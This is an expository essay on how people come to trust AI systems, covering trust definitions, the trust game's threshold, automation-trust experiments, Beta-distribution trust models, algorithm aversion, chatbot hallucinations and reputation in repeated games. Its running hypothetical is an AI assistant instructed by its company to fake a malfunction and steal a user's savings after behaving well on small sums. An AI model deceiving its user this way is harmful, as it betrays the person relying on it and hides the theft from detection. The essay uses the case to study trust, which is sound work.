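# How people come to trust AI systems by predicting what they will do

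## What trust has to do with prediction

Trust in an AI system is, roughly, the expectation that it will behave well enough to depend on. People judged bankers, doctors and autopilots this way long before they judged chatbots, and theories of trust come from several fields. Sociologists and economists have tended to treat trust as a bet. Psychologists who study automation treat it as an attitude that operators hold toward their machines, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can trust a machine at all. Nearly all of them think prediction plays some part in trust, but they disagree about how people make the prediction and whether trust involves anything more.

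*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) uses an example about savings that contains most of the difficulties of trusting an AI system. Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant that would manage the money. If Bobble and its assistant are honest, the arrangement earns $50,000, which she and the company split evenly. But Bobble may have instructed the assistant to fake a malfunction and steal both her savings and the profit.

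In ordinary speech, "trust" can mean several things. If Alice hands over the money, she *relies* on the assistant. Reliance is an act, and it turns out badly for her if the assistant fails. Her *trust* is what she thinks of the assistant, a state of mind that may or may not lead her to rely on it. *Trustworthiness* belongs to the trustee, the party she relies on. It is whatever makes the trustee act as Alice, the trustor, needs, whether or not she can see it.

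Alice may misjudge an assistant's trustworthiness in either direction, and how much she says she trusts it may not match how much she relies on it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, cites a cross-cultural preprint in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements about as much on the advice of either. Measuring only what these people said, or only what they did, would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

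### Two definitions

In 1988, the sociologist Diego Gambetta gave the best-known definition of trust as a forecast. *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) quotes his definition, in which trusting someone means judging the probability that he will do something helpful, or at least harmless, to be "high enough for us to consider engaging in some form of cooperation with him". This probability is subjective, meaning that it is the trustor's own degree of belief, and it can be badly wrong.

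Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, applies the same idea to machines. Let *m* be the probability Alice assigns to the assistant doing the job, and *n* the lowest probability she would accept. She trusts the assistant if *m* is at least *n*. On this view there is no deep difference between a reliable person and a reliable program. That is much of the view's appeal to people who study AI, but its critics reject it, including, as their title suggests, Castelfranchi and Falcone.

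Research on automation more often starts from the definition in Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, which describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Some earlier writers had defined trust as an expectancy, others as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, and others as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See placed these definitions in a sequence taken from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They class trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. The distinction matters in practice because reliance also depends on things other than trust. An operator may switch on an autopilot because she is overworked, or leave it off because engaging it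 takes more effort than it saves, and a researcher who inferred her trust from either choice would be wrong.

Lee and See call the match between a person's trust and the automation's real capabilities *calibration*. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted their navigation system too much. When it malfunctioned, nobody intervened, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automation too little and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

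Both definitions centre on an expectation, and work on human operators has treated prediction as the start of trust. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe a staged account, going back to Bonnie Muir's work of 1987, in which the operator first forms a mental model accurate enough to understand the system and predict its behaviour, and then considers whether the system performs its tasks correctly. But an expectation alone does not settle what Alice should do, because how high is "high enough", in Gambetta's phrase, depends on what she stands to win and lose.

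### The trust game and the trust threshold

Economists study this kind of decision with the *trust game*, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995. One player receives some money and may send any part of it to a second player. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. Researchers commonly treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of trustworthiness, though in the terms above the amount sent strictly measures reliance.

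Kovařík and colleagues simplify Alice's problem into a one-round game with two choices for each player. If Alice walks away, neither side gains or loses anything. If she hands over her savings and Bobble honours the deal, each gains $25,000. If she hands them over and Bobble betrays her, she loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000.

Suppose Alice puts the probability of honest dealing at *p*. Handing over the money brings her 25 with probability *p* and costs her 100 with probability 1 − *p*, so on average she comes out ahead when

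25*p* > 100(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* > 100/125 = 0.8.

In general, if *G* is the gain from honoured trust and *L* the loss from betrayal, reliance is worthwhile when *p* exceeds the *trust threshold*, *L*/(*L* + *G*). The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, stated the same rule in terms of odds, saying that a person should place trust if *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *L*/*G*. Alice's odds must be better than four to one. If she puts *p* at 0.85, she expects to gain $6,250, and if she puts it at 0.75, she expects to lose the same amount. As Coleman noted, the rule assumes that she neither likes nor dislikes risk for its own sake. A person who could not bear to lose her savings would want a higher probability before trusting.

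The threshold belongs to the task as much as to the trustee. Take some made-up variants of Alice's choice, again in thousands of dollars:

| What Alice hands over | Gain if honoured | Loss if betrayed | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All her savings, as above | 25 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Half her savings, for half the profit | 12.5 | 50 | 0.80 |
| All her savings, when the bank would have paid 4% | 21 | 104 | 0.83 |
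| All her savings, for a profit share of only 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.91 |
| A year's receipts to sort | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

With a forecast of 0.85, she should accept every one of these except the offer with the poor profit share. The assistant is the same in every row. Halving the sum doesn't change the threshold either, at least for someone indifferent to risk, because only the ratio of loss to gain matters. If the loss from failure is ten thousand times the gain from success, the threshold rises to 0.9999. The trustor then has to distinguish a system that fails once in ten thousand tries from one that fails twice, and few people have enough experience with anything to do that.

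Coleman argued that a trustor looks for information in order to move her estimate well clear of the point at which the decision could go either way. Information that leaves her estimate on the same side of that point therefore doesn't help her make this decision. If Alice puts *p* at 0.3, a favourable review that would raise it to 0.5, still below that point, is not worth paying for.

So far Alice has started with a value for *p*, but a problem arises if she works it out from Bobble's position. Once Bobble has the money, it gets 25 by honouring the deal and 150 by betraying her. The game ends there, so Bobble loses no later business by betraying her. If it cares only about the money, it will. Alice can see this, so she walks away. A promise beforehand would not help, because it changes none of the payoffs. Kovařík and colleagues state this result using Nash equilibria, which are pairs of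 strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. In all of them, Alice walks away because Bobble is too likely to betray her, and by the threshold any chance above one in five is too high.

This leaves both sides worse off, and Bobble would be $25,000 better off if it were unable to cheat. But the result depends on Alice being sure that Bobble cares only about the payoffs, and real trustors are seldom sure. If she believes that nine in ten companies would not cheat, out of honesty or habit, her confidence is above the threshold and she should hand over the money. Otherwise, either the payoffs have to change, through penalties or the prospect of repeat business, or Alice has to be able to find out more beforehand, for instance by running a copy of the assistant to see what it does.

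### Whether it can, and whether it will

Alice's forecast covers both whether the assistant can manage the money and whether it will do so in her interest. Coleman wrote of the trustee's capability and integrity, and his leading example involves both. A Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, for help, and a manager there had half an hour to decide whether to put up £200,000 without a contract or any other paperwork. The manager needed to believe that the shipowner was honest and able to repay. Everett and colleagues similarly distinguish between performance trust and moral trust in AI. They observe that autonomous weapons could turn out to be more efficient than human soldiers, but people still strongly distrust them, largely because they regard them as less moral.

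Since both conditions must hold, their probabilities are multiplied. If Alice thinks the assistant has a 0.9 chance of being able to do the job, and a 0.9 chance of doing it honestly if it is able, her overall forecast is 0.81, just above the threshold.

Castelfranchi and Falcone point out that doubts about competence and doubts about willingness call for different precautions, even if they would lower the estimate equally. Alice might check a clumsy assistant's work or start it on easier tasks, but a contract with a penalty would protect her better against a dishonest company. An incompetent assistant makes its mistakes whether the sum is large or small, so small jobs are fair evidence about larger ones of the same kind. A trustee that means to cheat has reason to wait until the sum is large enough to be worth stealing, so its good conduct up to that point is weak evidence that it will stay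 honest. Bobble's possible scheme is worse still, because the assistant would pretend to malfunction, and Alice might never learn whether she had suffered a theft or a breakdown.

Some philosophers think intentions matter more to trust than competence does. Chen reports Edna Ullmann-Margalit's view that someone who believes in another person's competence but not in his intentions distrusts him rather than partly trusting him. People disagree about whether software has intentions in any full sense. Alice doesn't need to settle this to predict what the assistant will do, because its instructions and the company's interests will influence its behavior either way.

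### Three possible trustees

The assistant moves the money, but Bobble instructs it and receives the money, so it is not obvious whether Alice is trusting the assistant or the company. Some experimenters have put an AI in the trustee's place in the trust game, and Everett and colleagues remark that AI systems are unlikely to value money in the way that humans do. In Alice's case, the $150,000 tempts the company. She therefore has to predict both the developer's motives and what the system will do given what the developer wants from it. Even an assistant that works perfectly can serve a dishonest Bobble. Chen describes sceptics who consider AI systems morally neutral and think the real trustee must be a human being who uses them. They may be right about blame, but Alice also needs to predict whether the software will work, and knowing that the people are honest does not tell her that.

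Most people can examine neither the system nor the company, so they rely on someone who vouches for both, such as an auditor, a regulator or an insurer. Coleman's shipowner got his money this way. A bank in Amsterdam paid the local shipyard that was holding his vessel, relying on a telex from Hambros. The bank would not have trusted the shipowner directly, but it trusted Hambros, which knew him. Coleman argued that to do this regularly, an intermediary must know a great deal about the people being trusted and have a very high standing with the people deciding whether to trust them.

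He distinguished intermediaries who advise from intermediaries who guarantee. An auditor who certifies Bobble's assistant gives advice. If Alice respects the auditor's judgement, her *p* goes up, but if the certificate proves wrong, she still loses her savings and the auditor loses credibility. An insurer who promises to cover half of any loss leaves *p* unchanged and cuts *L* from 100 to 50, which lowers the threshold from 0.8 to about 0.67. Alice can then accept without thinking any better of Bobble, provided that she trusts the insurer to pay.

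### Four accounts of the forecast

Suppose the assistant has carried out two hundred small transfers for Alice without a fault. If trust is an estimate of reliability that people learn by use, this record should raise it. Those who see trust as a bet on the other side's incentives would give the record little weight if Bobble stood to gain almost nothing by stealing a small transfer. Those who see trust as the reading of signals would count the record to the extent that an untrustworthy company would not have found it worthwhile to produce the same one. These three views differ over what should change Alice's forecast, and they can lead to opposite conclusions from the same two hundred transfers. Some philosophers disagree with all three about what trust is. They hold that Alice could put *p* at 0.99 and still only be relying on the assistant, because trusting someone also means expecting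 something *of* him and feeling betrayed if he lets you down, whereas the user of a faulty machine would only be disappointed.

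## Trust as an estimate of reliability learned by use

Psychologists and engineers who study how operators use machines would treat Alice's two hundred faultless transfers as evidence that the assistant is reliable. In their view, she learns about it much as she would learn about a new car, by using it, noticing how regularly it works, and coming to expect more of the same. She doesn't need to understand the software or have an opinion of Bobble's motives. This view is a natural starting point for AI, since few users know how these systems work inside but all of them have some experience of the results. It is also easy to test, because researchers can build a machine, make it fail on purpose, and observe how the operators' trust changes.

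### From couples to machines

The theory began in 1985, when the psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna proposed that trust between romantic partners grows in three stages. Jieun Lee (2020) describes these stages in detail in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Trust first rests on *predictability*, when one partner behaves consistently enough for the other to anticipate their actions. With time, people shift their attention from single acts to the partner as a person, whom they come to see as *dependable*. The last stage is *faith*, the confidence that the partner will be caring in situations that past experience has not tested.

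In papers published in 1987 and 1994, Bonnie Muir applied the three stages to machines. An operator would first learn that a controller does the same thing in the same conditions, then conclude that the machine as a whole is dependable, and finally expect it to cope with conditions she has never seen it face. To describe what the operator expects, Muir drew on the sociologist Bernard Barber, who wrote that people expect technical competence from one another and expect those with a duty toward them to put their interests first. Muir and her colleague Neville Moray predicted that competence would matter more than duty in people's trust in machines, and their experiments, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), confirmed this.

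The order of the stages was less well supported. Faith in the machine best predicted the operators' overall trust at first, followed later by dependability and finally by predictability, the reverse of what Muir had proposed. Lee and See attributed this to the operators having read a description of the automation's purpose before they saw it do anything, which left them only its purpose to judge by. When Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 male students, dependability predicted trust best throughout. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022) revisited the question in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* after that failure to replicate.

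Trust probably doesn't develop in a fixed sequence, and people build it from whatever information they have. The simpler claim that trust follows the machine's performance as the operator observes it also needs some qualification. With a few notable exceptions, the operators in Muir and Moray's experiments changed their trust very little as they gained experience, but they did change it when a fault occurred.

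### Faults in a milk plant

Muir, Moray and John Lee, who later wrote the review with See, used a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurizes milk. In the version that Jieun Lee reprogrammed, a pump sends raw milk from a vat through a heater. Milk that reaches between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes on to the output vat. Cooler milk goes back through the heater, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator tries to pasteurize as much milk as possible, and can type commands to set the pump's speed or leave the pump on automatic. The experimenter introduces faults and asks the operator to rate their trust. The computer records whether the operator or the automatic system was controlling the pump, so the experimenter can compare trust with reliance.

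John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four such experiments under Moray's supervision. One compared temporary faults with continuous ones and found that both affected trust over several trials. Trust dropped most immediately after a fault, and the remaining effect shrank roughly exponentially over later trials. According to Lee and See, trust did not fully recover even after the automation had improved. When a fault was continuous, trust kept falling until the operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

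Whether operators ran the pump manually depended on their confidence in their own skill as well as their trust in the automatic controller. They tended to take manual control when their self-confidence exceeded their trust. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of three automatic controllers, which is high for a psychological model. The result held up in a further experiment with different faults. But the biases matched the operators' general attitudes toward automation, so the model partly captured attitudes they already had rather than something they learned from using the plant.

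Self-confidence can also be mistaken. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in their own ability than in an automated system modelled on their behaviour, although the two performed equally well. In another experiment, drivers used a navigation aid that made errors. Drivers who knew the city, and so had a good alternative to the aid, lost more trust in it and relied on it less than drivers who did not know the city.

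Muir and Moray's operators reacted to any sign of incompetence, even one that had no effect on the plant's output. If they came to distrust one function of an automatic component, they also trusted its other functions less, but their distrust did not spread to an independent component in the same plant. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large, constant error. An operator can allow for a pump that always delivers a fifth too little, but not for one that is sometimes slightly high and sometimes slightly low. This finding is some of the best evidence that trust in machines is a matter of prediction, because if trust depended only on the damage done, the large error should have reduced it more.

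### Over-reliance and under-reliance

If trust is an estimate, it can be wrong in more ways than being too high or too low. Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and the system's real capability, and they define two other properties of trust as well.

*Resolution* is how finely someone's trust distinguishes between better and worse systems. Suppose Alice tries five assistants whose success rates range from 60% to 99%, and her trust in each falls between 78% and 82%. She is about right on average, but her trust does little to help her choose among them.

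*Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of a system or a particular time. If Alice trusts the assistant to sort receipts but doubts its tax advice, her trust has high functional specificity. If she also notices that the assistant has been getting worse since last Tuesday, her trust has high temporal specificity. The operators who kept their distrust of one component from spreading to another showed functional specificity.

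Poor calibration leads to one of two failures. In *over-reliance*, which Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called misuse in 1997, people depend on automation for things it cannot do. Lee and See give the example of pilots who did not take control of their Airbus A320 while the autopilot was crashing it. In *under-reliance*, or disuse, people reject automation that would have helped them.

Experiments on monitoring suggest how over-reliance develops. When people only had to watch an automated system, they caught almost all of its failures. They missed many more when they also had other tasks and the system was highly reliable. To check whether inexperienced participants or an unrealistic number of faults explained this, the researchers repeated the experiments with experienced pilots and with rare faults, and got the same result. In one flight simulation, giving the monitoring task back to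 the participants for ten minutes substantially improved their detection of later failures.

An operator can miss a failure without over-relying on the automation. Checking takes time, and Moray argued that an operator who weighs that time against the chance of a fault will miss some faults. People who trust automation are also not always careless. In one study that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a questionnaire meant to measure complacency detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%.

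How much people learn about a machine depends on how much they already trust it. John Lee's operators watched automation less often when they trusted it. Someone who trusts a machine is therefore likely to miss its occasional faults, and her trust keeps growing. Someone who distrusts it switches it off and never finds out that it has improved. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust in the pump controllers did not fully recover. They also point out that if two operators start with slightly different levels of trust in the same machine, one could end up running it fully automatically and the other fully manually.

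How much an operator can learn about automation without relying on it depends on what the automation does. If a system only points out possible targets, she can check its accuracy without acting on its advice, but she can learn about a pump controller only by letting it run the pump. If Alice is nervous, she might ask the assistant to recommend transfers for a month and compare them with her own choices, which would teach her a good deal about its skill at little risk.

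### Trust as the mean of a Beta distribution

The idea of learning from a record can be made exact. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent a person's trust by a Beta distribution, a curve that spreads belief over all the values between 0 and 1. Two numbers, *α* and *β*, fix its shape. They work like running totals of good and bad experiences, and the level of trust is the mean of the curve:

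trust = *α*/(*α* + *β*)

Each success adds *w*ₛ to *α*, and each failure adds *w*_f to *β*. A statistician estimating the machine's reliability would set both weights to 1, but Guo and Yang let them differ from person to person.

Suppose Alice starts from *α* = 1 and *β* = 1, which treats every level of reliability as equally likely and puts her trust at 0.5. The assistant then gets 18 jobs right and 2 wrong. With equal weights, *α* rises to 19 and *β* to 3, and her trust is 19/22, or 0.86. If each failure counts five times as much as a success, *β* rises to 11 and her trust is 19/30, or 0.63. Her threshold for handing over her savings was 0.8, so after the same experience she would hand them over with equal weights but not if failures count for more.

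More experience would not bring the two results together. If the machine's true reliability is *r*, trust in this model settles in the long run at

*rw*ₛ/(*rw*ₛ + (1 − *r*)*w*_f).

If a machine succeeds nine times in ten, a person who weights successes and failures equally will come to estimate its reliability at 0.9, which is correct. A person who weights each failure five times as heavily as a success will settle at about 0.64, however long they use the machine. The machine would have to succeed 20 times in 21 for that person's estimate to reach 0.8.

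Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from 39 people who had each steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats, with the help of automatic alerts that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Each person completed 100 trials and rated their trust after every one. To predict a person's remaining ratings, Guo and Yang combined typical parameter values from the other 38 people with that person's own ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that. The average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a time-series model of the kind John Lee had used and 0.139 for a third model, Optimo.

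Those rival models were at some disadvantage because Guo and Yang had limited them to the machine's record, leaving out what the person did in response to it. The new model's accuracy also depended partly on how often people rated their trust. Its error rose to 0.085 when it received a new rating only every 25 trials and fell to 0.059 when it received one every other trial. Still, an error of 0.07 is small, and most people's ratings did fit the model, varying early on and settling later. For most of them, failures carried more weight than successes.

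The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types. Most were "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the drones' performance and then steadied. The trust of "oscillators" kept swinging up and down. The four "disbelievers" nearly always reported very low trust, whatever the drones did. One of the two measures used to sort participants was how badly the model had predicted each person, so the label "oscillator" partly reflects the model's failure and not just the participant's personality. The disbelievers are harder for the theory to explain, because they saw a hundred trials and seem to have learned nothing from them, or at least nothing they were willing to report as trust.

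The model also ignores the order of events. Ten successes followed by two failures give the same *α* and *β* as two failures followed by ten successes. But order affects real operators' trust. John Lee found that a fault's effect on trust was strongest when the fault was recent and then faded. Other studies in Lee and See's review found that a bad start did lasting damage to trust, even when reliability later improved. Someone who thinks the machine may have changed has good reason to give more weight to its recent behavior.

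### Whether people punish errors too much

When trust is already high, a single failure should lower it more than a single success raises it, because the failure is more surprising. If Alice's trust is 0.86 and she gives successes and failures equal weight, one more success would raise it to 0.87, and one more failure would lower it to 0.83, a change about six times as large before rounding. The unequal weights alone therefore don't show that people are unfair to machines. To show that people overreact, researchers have to compare people's reactions with this kind of benchmark, or with how they treat a human who makes the same mistakes.

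According to Lee and See's summary, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2002 that people were more likely to neglect an automated aid than a human one, even though they said they preferred the automated one. Dzindolet's team attributed this partly to expectations, because people who expected the automation to be perfect were liable to stop using it when they found that it was not.

The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. Participants chose whether to bet on forecasts made by a statistical algorithm or by a human. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less willing to bet on it than those who had not, even when they had also seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake. This is hard to defend statistically,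 because the people who had seen the forecasts chose worse despite having better evidence.

One explanation is that people misjudge how machines fail. If Alice believes that a program either works perfectly or is broken, a single error proves to her that it is broken, and given that belief, she is right to stop using it. She would not conclude the same from a human forecaster's error, because everyone knows that good forecasters are sometimes wrong. Her mistake would be in what she believes about the machine, not in how she weighs the evidence. Telling her in advance how often the program errs should then help more than urging her to be fair to it. Consistent with this, Lee and See report that operators do rely on faulty automation when they know about the fault beforehand.

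Later work has narrowed the claim. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2018 that people would use an imperfect algorithm much more readily if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Aversion therefore seems to be mainly a response to seeing errors rather than a general dislike of machines.

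A sharp fall in trust may not be unique to machines. In *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000), operators shared control of a simulated plant with either an automatic controller or what they believed was another person. The same software ran the pump in both cases, and when it began to perform badly, trust dropped quickly whichever partner the operators thought they had. But their trust was more closely tied to what they delegated when they thought the partner was a machine. When they thought it was a person, their choices also depended on how trustworthy they believed they seemed to that person.

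Trust can also recover better than it did in the milk plant. In *The More You Know*, Kraus and colleagues (2019) studied drivers of a partly automated car that occasionally asked them to take back control. According to Jieun Lee's account of the results, trust dipped right after such a request, then went on rising as the car drove without error. The drivers could hardly avoid seeing the car do well again, whereas a plant operator who had switched the pump to manual would not see its automatic control working.

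### What people report and what they do

Nearly all the measurements of trust so far are ratings. Ratings are easy to collect, and in the milk plant they agreed well with what the operators did. But among Dzindolet's participants and the people who took moral advice from AI, what people said conflicted with what they did.

The same problem affects research on chatbots, where the behaviour is harder to see. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT between December 2024 and January 2025. They wanted to know how trust changes when people encounter hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. Of the respondents, 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a minor loss, and 31% a significant one. The share reporting no change is much larger than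 we would expect if people punished every visible error as harshly as the work on algorithm aversion might suggest.

But it isn't clear what the respondents meant by trust. One said that he trusted the information completely when it was all right for it to be wrong, but only "more like 70-80%" when it had to be correct. This makes no sense as a forecast, because higher stakes don't make an answer less likely to be true. He was probably describing his willingness to act on the answer. In terms of Alice's choice, the stakes had raised his threshold, and he reported this as lower trust. Eleven per cent of the respondents described adjusting their trust to the situation in a similar way. Ryser and colleagues regard this as calibration, and it may well be sensible, but it isn't evidence that these people knew how often ChatGPT was right.

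The survey also affected the trust it was measuring. It included an example of a hallucination, and a few respondents who had not known about the problem seem to have lost their trust while filling in the form. One of them wondered whether to stop using ChatGPT altogether, but nobody checked whether she did.

The survey contains little about reliance, and that little comes from other surveys. In a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees said they relied on the output of AI systems without checking its accuracy, and more than half said that relying on it too much had led to mistakes in their work. These figures are self-reported, so they may be too high or too low. They do suggest that a user can lose trust in a chatbot, say so in a questionnaire, and still copy its answers into reports. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to record the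 same people's trust and checking over time, as John Lee did with his operators.

### A failure rate that stays the same

Guo and Yang note that their formula for the level where trust settles holds only if the machine's reliability stays constant. They also assume that the person sees at once whether each job has succeeded. A pump in a simulated plant comes close to meeting both conditions, but a chatbot meets neither very well.

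The feedback users learn from can be wrong, because they count an error they don't notice as a success. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 14% of users did not know whether they had ever encountered a hallucination. If Alice had noticed only one of the assistant's two failures, she would have counted 19 successes and 1 failure. With equal weights, her trust would have been 20/22, or 0.91, instead of 0.86. Users who give too much weight to the errors they notice may still trust a system too much because they miss others.

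A user who knows exactly how often a model is right may still not know whether to trust its next answer. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust*, make this point about the confidence language models report in their answers. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish true answers from false ones. Lee and See would have called this poor resolution.

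Yona and colleagues argue that the problem is severe for factual questions that models answer from memory, without searching. They simulated a model with a 25% error rate and a confidence signal about as good as those in published studies. To reduce its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model also had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With the best signal in the range they found, it still lost about 28% of them. A user who does not know the subject will usually have less evidence about which answers are wrong than the model's confidence signal provides. She can learn from long use that about one answer in four is wrong without getting better at identifying the wrong ones.

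A system's reliability also varies with the kind of question, and how people generalize from one kind to another is a separate problem. Reliability may change again when the developer replaces the model, which can happen without any visible change to the product. Someone with years of experience with the old model could then be confident and wrong about the new one. A person who gave more weight to recent results would adapt faster, but her estimate would rest on fewer results.

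All of these are problems of estimating a rate, and a user could reduce them by checking more answers, keeping separate records for different tasks, and starting again after an update. The view has more trouble accounting for a trustee that behaves differently *because* someone trusts it. Lee and See noted that people often behave well to get a favourable response, and that each side in a human relationship is aware of the other's trust. They saw no such symmetry between people and machines. Whether a pump fails, for example, does not depend on whether the operator is watching it. Lee and See added, however, that automation embodies the intentions of its designers.

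For Alice, those people are at Bobble. If she starts from *α* = 1 and *β* = 1, two hundred faultless transfers would raise her trust to 201/202, or 0.995, far above her threshold of 0.8. The formula gives the same value whether Bobble is honest or is waiting to steal a larger sum.

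## Trust as a bet on the other side's incentives

Alice learns little about Bobble from her two hundred small transfers if it had almost nothing to gain by stealing one. Economists would tell her to look instead at what Bobble stands to gain or lose by its next move. On this view, she can trust a party that would not gain by betraying her.

Predicting from incentives is most useful when Alice has no record to go on. Suppose she has never used the assistant and thinks poorly of Bobble, but the contract makes the company forfeit $200,000 if her money disappears, and an independent bank already holds that sum. Theft would bring Bobble $150,000 and cost it $200,000, so it does better to be honest and take its $25,000. Alice can hand over her savings on the first day as long as she believes Bobble can work out that stealing would lose it money. She can also predict what Bobble will do under conditions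 she has never seen. If the penalty clause expires next year, she knows today that she should stop relying on it then, whereas someone who only counts successes would find out from her first loss.

The argument addresses only Bobble's willingness, not its competence, though a penalty for any loss would at least give Bobble a reason to test the software first.

Game theorists often define trust partly by the trustee's motive. Razin and Feigh (2021), in *Committing to interdependence*, list the usual conditions for a trust game. The trustor must end up better off than if she had walked away when her trust is honoured, and worse off when it is betrayed. The trustee must gain more by honouring her trust than by not being trusted at all, and more still by betraying it. Alice's original choice meets all of these conditions. The penalty removes the temptation to betray her, so by this definition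 she would no longer be playing a trust game. Razin and Feigh find this last requirement somewhat cynical, since it limits trust to cases where the trustee would like to betray it, and they leave it out of their own work.

### Repeating the game

In a single round without a penalty, Bobble takes the money. Suppose that Alice instead offers the same deal every year and will never deal with Bobble again after a theft. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight Bobble gives to next year's money compared with this year's. It is low if Bobble is impatient, or if Alice may well leave for some other reason. In thousands of dollars, permanent honesty is worth

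25 + 25*δ* + 25*δ*² + … = 25/(1 − *δ*).

Theft brings 150 now and nothing later, so honesty pays when 25/(1 − *δ*) is at least 150, which requires *δ* to be at least 5/6. If Bobble values future money as much as present money and *δ* is the chance of another round, the relationship must last at least six rounds on average, because six rounds of honest profit equal one theft.

This result depends on the stakes staying the same. Suppose Bobble earns $250 from each of Alice's small transfers, and one day she hands over all her savings. Stealing them would bring Bobble $125,000 more than honouring the deal. If it honoured the deal, it would need 500 more small transfers to make up the difference. The prospect of repeat business can therefore be enough to stop Bobble from stealing the small transfers but not enough to stop it from stealing the savings.

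Alice also has to recognise a theft when it happens. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, stress that repetition supports cooperation only if the players have enough information to respond to each other's past actions. Bobble fakes a malfunction to deny her that information. Suppose she recognises a theft with probability *q*, and otherwise takes it for a breakdown and tries again. A Bobble that steals every year can then expect 150/(1 − *δ*(1 − *q*)). The longer the future Bobble stands to lose, the fewer thefts she has to catch for honesty to earn it as much. She has to catch all of them if *δ* is exactly 5/6, about 56% if it is 0.9, and about 5% if it is 0.99.

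Even when all these conditions hold, trust is possible but not guaranteed. If Alice expects Bobble to steal every year, she walks away every year, so Bobble has no future business to protect, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The payoffs do not determine whether they end up in this pattern or in one of trust.

In the standard repeated game, the game remaining after two hundred honest rounds is identical to the one at the start. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) point out in *Reputations in Repeated Games* that customers therefore have no more reason to expect good service from a firm that has always provided it than from a new one. Yet, as they remark, people are warier of a stranger selling a watch on a subway platform than of an established jeweller. To explain this, economists had to assume that customers are unsure what kind of firm they face.

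### Why a clean record can be weak evidence

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) models how such uncertainty affects a reputation for toughness, but the reasoning also applies to honesty. A monopolist faces a fixed number of possible rivals, who decide one after another whether to enter the market. If a rival enters, the monopolist either fights by cutting prices or gives way. An ordinary monopolist loses money by fighting.

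The economist Reinhard Selten had shown that if everyone knows this, the monopolist never fights. It gives way to the last rival because there are no later ones to deter. Fighting the second-to-last rival would then deter no one, so it gives way there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier rival, back to the first. By the same argument, Alice and Bobble could not keep dealing honestly if both knew which year would be the last and Alice was sure that Bobble cared only about money.

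Kreps and Wilson added a small chance that the monopolist is a "strong" type that enjoys fighting. In their worked example, the chance is one in ten, and a rival will enter only if it thinks a fight is less likely than not. While at least five rivals remain, even a weak monopolist would fight any of them, because giving way would lead all the others to enter. The rivals know this and stay out. The first to enter is the third from last, and a weak monopolist fights it one time in three. If the monopolist does fight, the last two rivals raise their estimate that it is strong from one in ten to one in four. Before that, the estimate stays at one in ten however long the series has been, because both types would have behaved the same way.

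In a second 1982 paper, Kreps and Wilson joined Paul Milgrom and John Roberts to apply the idea to cooperation. They assumed that a few players can only play *tit-for-tat*, cooperating at first and then copying their partner's last move. According to *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (1993), these players matter mainly because many others pretend to be like them.

Suppose Alice thinks there is a 0.6 chance that Bobble is honest. If a dishonest Bobble would also have left her small transfers alone, the chance is still 0.6 after two hundred of them, whereas the formula that counted successes put her trust at 0.995. If a dishonest Bobble would have had a 1% chance of stealing each transfer, its chance of reaching two hundred without a theft is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. Alice's estimate then rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.13), or about 0.92. The same record can therefore leave her estimate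 below or above her threshold of 0.8, depending on how tempting the small transfers were to a dishonest Bobble.

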